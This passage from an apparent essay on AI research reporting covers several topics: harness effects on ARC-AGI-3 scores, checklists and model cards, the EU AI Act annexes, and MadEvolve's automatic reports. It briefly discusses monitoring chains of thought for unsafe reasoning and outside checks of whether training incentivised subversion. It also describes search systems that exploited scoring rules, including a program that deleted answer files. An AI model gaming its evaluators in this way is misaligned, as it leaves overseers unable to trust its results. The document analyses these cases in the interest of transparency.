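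In one such case, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally had access to the chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. The company presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written by an outside researcher, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The disclosure and the review make the evidence easier to judge, but they apply only to those training runs.

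OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company evaluates, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A report that relies on written reasoning should include such results. It should also state whether any grader could read the reasoning, in which training runs, and what the grader had to score. Stating that the grader scored only the final answer is not enough, because any reasoning the grader can read may influence the score.

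### The software around the model

Nobody can use or test a language model's weights without a harness, and the harness can matter more than any other setting. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the two harnesses.

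The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
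|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different harnesses and different effort settings ("max" and "high", respectively). At equal effort, the harness makes a difference of 36 to 81 points. With the Provider Adapter, effort changes the score by only about three points.

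Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

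OpenAI concludes that evaluations should use such settings because its products do. ARC Prize replies in effect that the two setups measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer made for it. Both are reasonable, but a score from one is not comparable with a score from the other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the Provider Adapter, with Sol's 7.8 per cent, from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement on Sol's 7.8.

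Strands Agents, which makes software for building harnesses, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its product, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. The higher figure is the vendor's own, and the comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes results by harness.

A report on a language model should publish the harness code, or at least describe what the model could remember, which tools it had, how many attempts it got and how much reasoning it could do. To support a claim that one model is better than another, both should be tested in the same harness, or in two harnesses developed with similar effort. To support a claim about a product, the model should be tested in the harness that customers will use.

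### Too costly to repeat, too large to read

Reading the best programs exposed the scheduler that left out 99 of 100 transactions. Nobody can read a network's weights this way. Testing each weight separately, as Thompson did with his circuit's cells, would take more than 5,500 years for a network with 35 billion weights, even at five seconds per test. It would also miss weights that matter only in combination.

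Training another copy would answer many of the questions that reading can't, but only a few companies can afford to do this for the largest models. Smaller networks are more affordable to train. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, could train 50 image networks. Tang and colleagues could separate the influence of starting weights from that of data order because the developers of Pythia had trained and released versions that differ in these respects. The developers had also released *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training. By comparing these, Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on a preference and its ability to acquire one develop at different stages, which the final weights alone could not have shown. But such results may not apply to models thousands of times larger.

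For a large model, outsiders therefore depend on what the developer saved and is willing to share. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of this material. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, whose team will work inside the company for four months. Apollo is to receive selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training. It will use these to test claims, including that "Training did not incentivize subversion" and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its public reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any omissions affect what readers can conclude.

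## What reporting rules ask for and how far they are followed

Apollo's access to OpenAI's training records depends on a contract. Most authors have no such contract and instead follow a conference checklist, a documentation form or, for some products in the European Union, a law.

### Checklists for research papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper, answering each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. Among other things, they have to state how they chose their settings and how much computing each experiment needed. Under the guidelines, they must also disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed experiments. An author can comply by writing that the project used more, without giving the number of failed runs or their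 results.

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, by Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter, is more demanding. It contains 14 recommendations, which the two researchers also turned into a checklist. One of them gives a formula for the budget. Suppose a team runs $k$ searches, each taking time $T_{\text{search}}$, compares the $k$ winners in a validation phase that takes $T_{\text{valid}}$ for each, and then trains the best one for time $T_{\text{final}}$. The total is

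$$k\,(T_{\text{search}} + T_{\text{valid}}) + T_{\text{final}}.$$

Four searches of 10 hours each, 2 hours of validation for each of the four winners and 20 hours of final training add up to 68 hours. A team that only wants to identify a good layout may leave out the final training and report 48 hours. A paper that gave only the time of the successful search would report 10 hours.

Lindauer and Hutter also ask authors to report the settings of the search method and how they chose them. For DARTS, these settings can determine whether the search produces a leading result or a useless layout. If a new dataset requires new settings, the time spent tuning them should count towards the budget. Sentences such as "We slightly tuned the hyperparameters" are too vague to help anyone repeat the work.

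They also advise authors to publish their code as is, labelled as a prototype, because those who plan to tidy it up first often never release it. None of the 14 recommendations requires authors to test a layout on other data, although the paper separately warns that the same two datasets still dominated the field after more than 300 papers.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for a different kind of work, in which scientists use machine learning to study subjects such as disease or civil war. Nineteen researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine agreed on it, and a journal published it in 2024. Its questions cover the source of the data, the separation of training and test data, and the situations in which the findings might not hold. Kapoor and colleagues intend it for referees, journals and researchers who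 are still designing a study. Early use matters because researchers cannot reliably reconstruct some of the answers later, as AlphaEvolve's users found when they lost track of their own experiments.

### Forms for data, models and rewards

Other forms describe a dataset or a model instead of a paper. A *datasheet* records why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains and how they processed it. A *model card* describes a trained model, its intended uses and its test results, preferably with separate results for the groups of people and conditions that may affect performance.

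*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that datasheets cover the data in a machine-learning task and model cards cover the model, but neither covers the third basic element, the optimisation problem. This element defines what counts as success. The paper proposes a *Reward Report* for the optimisation problem, written partly before training and partly afterwards.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into a document that designers keep updating after release, and gives a worked example for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), a reward report has six sections. One covers how designers measure performance and how they expect the system to fail, another covers the outside parties the system will interact with, and the last contains a log of changes.

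This log comes closer than the other forms to a history of the evaluator. Designers who write down in advance how a score could mislead them can later compare their list with the exploits the search found. But the log is meant for one system in use and has no place for the thousands of candidates and abandoned runs that may have come before that system.

### Ten items compared

The table compares the six instruments on ten parts of the record. "Environment" means the hardware and software, and "conditions tested" means results outside the conditions of the search. A dash means the instrument has no question about that part, though authors may still report it.

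| Item | NeurIPS checklist | Architecture-search checklist | REFORMS | Model card | Datasheet | Reward Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Yes |
| Evaluator | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Partly |
| Data origin | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
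| Budget | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| All attempts | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| Human interventions | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| Exploits found | – | – | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| Conditions tested | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |

Some of the partial entries are weak. The three checklists count as covering human interventions only because they require authors to explain how they chose their settings, which is much less than a log of every change to a prompt. REFORMS covers only exploits that come from leaked data, and a Reward Report covers failures in general. None of the six would have required GenProg's developers to mention the program that deleted the files of correct answers.

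Only the list written for architecture search has an entry for the search space. The other forms suit projects in which people choose one model and train it. Gideoni and colleagues observe that in code evolution, people normally design the search space, the domain knowledge and the evaluation by hand, and the search leaves all three fixed. An author could therefore fill in most of these forms conscientiously and still omit the parts that contributed most to the result.

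### What European regulators can see

The European Union's AI Act lists the required documents in Annex IV for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and in Annex XI for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Both annexes require a description of "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and of what the developer designed the system or model to optimise for.

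This wording covers much of what earlier sections called designers' choices and hidden assumptions. A developer must also describe the computing resources used, where the data came from and how it was selected. Annex IV also requires dated and signed test reports and a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime. For the most capable general-purpose models, Annex XI requires evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of the measures for adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

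Neither annex explicitly requires a count of discarded runs or a list of exploits found during training. Abandoning a scoring rule is arguably a key design choice, but the developer is the first to decide which choices are "key". An assumption that nobody at the company has noticed will not appear in the documents.

The public does not see most of this material. Developers of general-purpose models must give the Annex XI documents to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of information, and everyone else gets a summary of the training content. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice includes a model documentation form with entries for the main design choices in training and the reasons for them. The form shows whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities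 or companies that use the model.

As of December 2026, the duties for general-purpose models apply to models released since August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so Annex IV does not bind anyone yet. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to produce the Annex XI documents unless the model is among the most capable. The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, so it would not normally cover an evolved circle packing or a new algorithm for astronomers.

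### Scores for public disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and assessed companies that earlier editions had not. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about a group of subjects that included training data and training compute, both of which belong in any record of how a network was produced.

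The three highest-scoring companies mainly sell to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that these five want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish motives. The index also found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own transparency reports and worked more closely with its researchers, so a score partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise.

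A company could meet its duties under Annex XI and still get a low score, because the index counts public information and the Annex XI documents go to regulators. The index therefore can't show whether companies comply with the Act.

There is less evidence about research papers. Lindauer and Hutter chose not to single out flawed papers, including their own, but said that readers who opened any five recent papers on architecture search would very likely find most of the problems. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, still had to encourage authors to attach the checklist. It also notes that many papers use one training procedure during the search and another for the final test, so authors should publish the code for both.

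These are experts' impressions, not counts. Even counting completed checklists would not be enough, because a "yes" can be wrong. A proper audit would compare the answers with the papers and code and check whether someone else can find the promised information.

### A report written by the search system

Software can write part of the record. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) presents a code-evolution system for cosmology that produces a report after every run. The system stores each program with its score, the language model that proposed it and the edit that created it. It uses these entries to trace the best program back to the initial one and list the change in score at each step. A language model then compares the two programs and explains the differences, and the software combines everything into an eight-part document.

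Li and colleagues made four runs on three tasks, with 2,126 new programs in total. The table compares the contents they list for an automatic report with what they disclose in their own paper.

| Item | Automatic report | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Full code of the first and best programs; limits on some parameters | Prompts with further restrictions |
| Algorithm | Main settings and language models | Full description of selection and editing |
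| Evaluator | Scores on each measure | Scoring rules and a penalty |
| Environment | Not listed | Processor, graphics cards and software versions |
| Data origin | Not listed | Names of the simulations used for scoring and testing |
| Budget | Duration, generations and number of programs | Model fees of "hundreds of dollars" for all experiments |
| All attempts | Success rate within the run | Early runs mentioned but not counted |
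| Human interventions | Not listed | Changes to prompts and scoring after early runs |
| Exploits found | Not listed | One exploit and its remedy |
| Conditions tested | Results by scale or by simulation, where applicable | Separate test simulations; a finer grid for one task |

The paper includes the most useful part of the missing history. One task was to reconstruct the early distribution of matter in the universe from the later one. The first scoring rule averaged the agreement between the reconstruction and the truth over all length scales. The search raised this average by finding algorithms that were less accurate at large scales but slightly more accurate at others. Li and colleagues call these algorithms scientifically useless, because the signal that cosmologists want is mainly at large scales.

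They then added a penalty. Let $\bar r$ be the average correlation between the reconstruction and the truth, $r_j$ the correlation at one of eight large scales, and $b_j$ the starting program's correlation at the same scale. The new score was

$$\text{score} = \bar r - 10\,\max_j\,\max(0,\ b_j - r_j).$$

At one of these large scales, the starting program had a correlation of 0.995. A candidate that lowered it to 0.985 would lose at least 0.1 points. That loss would cancel more than half of the gain in the first of the four reported runs, where the average correlation rose by 0.172, from 0.752 to 0.924.

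They also rewrote the prompts after early runs. They added the eight values and the penalty, told the model to use only operations that allow gradients, and limited the number of adjustable parameters. At the paper's end, they state that language models can significantly improve such algorithms "without human intervention" if somebody provides a clear measure of performance. This is a fair description of a single run but misleading about the whole project, because people used the failures of early runs to change the scoring and the prompts for later ones.

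The budget is also hard to reconstruct. Evaluating a program on this task took 3 to 30 minutes, so evaluating the first run's 1,165 programs one after another would take 2 to 24 days. Computing time for evaluation was the bottleneck, so model fees alone would be a poor measure of the budget. The automatic report includes the run's duration but omits the preliminary runs, which the team typically stopped after 30 to 50 generations.

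Results on other measures deserve as much space as the main score. A second run, which started from the best human method, raised the average correlation from 0.933 to 0.959. But another correlation measure fell from 0.660 to 0.639, and on a finer grid the evolved program did worse than the human method at small scales. Li and colleagues report both losses. An automatic comparison of all measures could also show the first loss, but someone has to decide to test on a finer grid to find the second.

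The stored scores are more trustworthy than the written explanations. According to the automatic report on the first run, one smoothing step treated directions differently to correct a distortion caused by the motion of galaxies, but the simulations contained no such distortion. The human experts found that the step smoothed almost equally in all directions and that removing the directional feature made no significant difference. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the reports and had also written the best program of that run, so the explanation was not an independent review, though a different model might have made the same mistake.

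### Objections to fuller records

Companies object that a complete record would reveal their methods to competitors. Disclosure to regulators or auditors, as under the AI Act and in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, avoids much of this risk, but readers then have to trust people whose evidence they can't see. Lindauer and Hutter acknowledge that industrial researchers often depend on company software they can't release, but point to several industrial teams that published their search code anyway. Companies can also support the main claim with an open example, as López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend, and keep only the commercial product confidential.

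The security objection is strongest for evaluators and exploits. If a company publishes its test questions, later models may train on them, and a detailed description of an exploit can help others use it before it is fixed. These are good reasons to delay publication or show the details to an auditor first. They don't justify hiding that an exploit occurred, since a company can usually disclose whether it repeated the search and how many runs the exploit affected without revealing how the exploit worked.

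The effort of documenting a search is a more serious problem for small teams. Software can log the programs, scores, settings and computing time, as MadEvolve does for most of these, and authors can publish the log unedited. They still have to write down why they changed a prompt or stopped a run. Simpler methods need less documentation. According to Gideoni and colleagues, a typical code-evolution system has tens of settings of its own, while sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none. Authors who can't show that the added complexity helps could reduce the work by using a simpler method.

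The last objection is that people fill in forms without thinking. Questions that authors can answer with "yes" make this easy, and a longer form may make it worse. A shorter form with factual questions would be harder to fill in carelessly. For example, authors would have to answer "How many runs did you start, and how many appear in the paper?" with two numbers, which a referee can compare with the log. The form can leave out anything readers can find in the published code, but it should keep the questions that only the people involved can answer, such as why they discarded a run or what they had seen before they changed the scoring.
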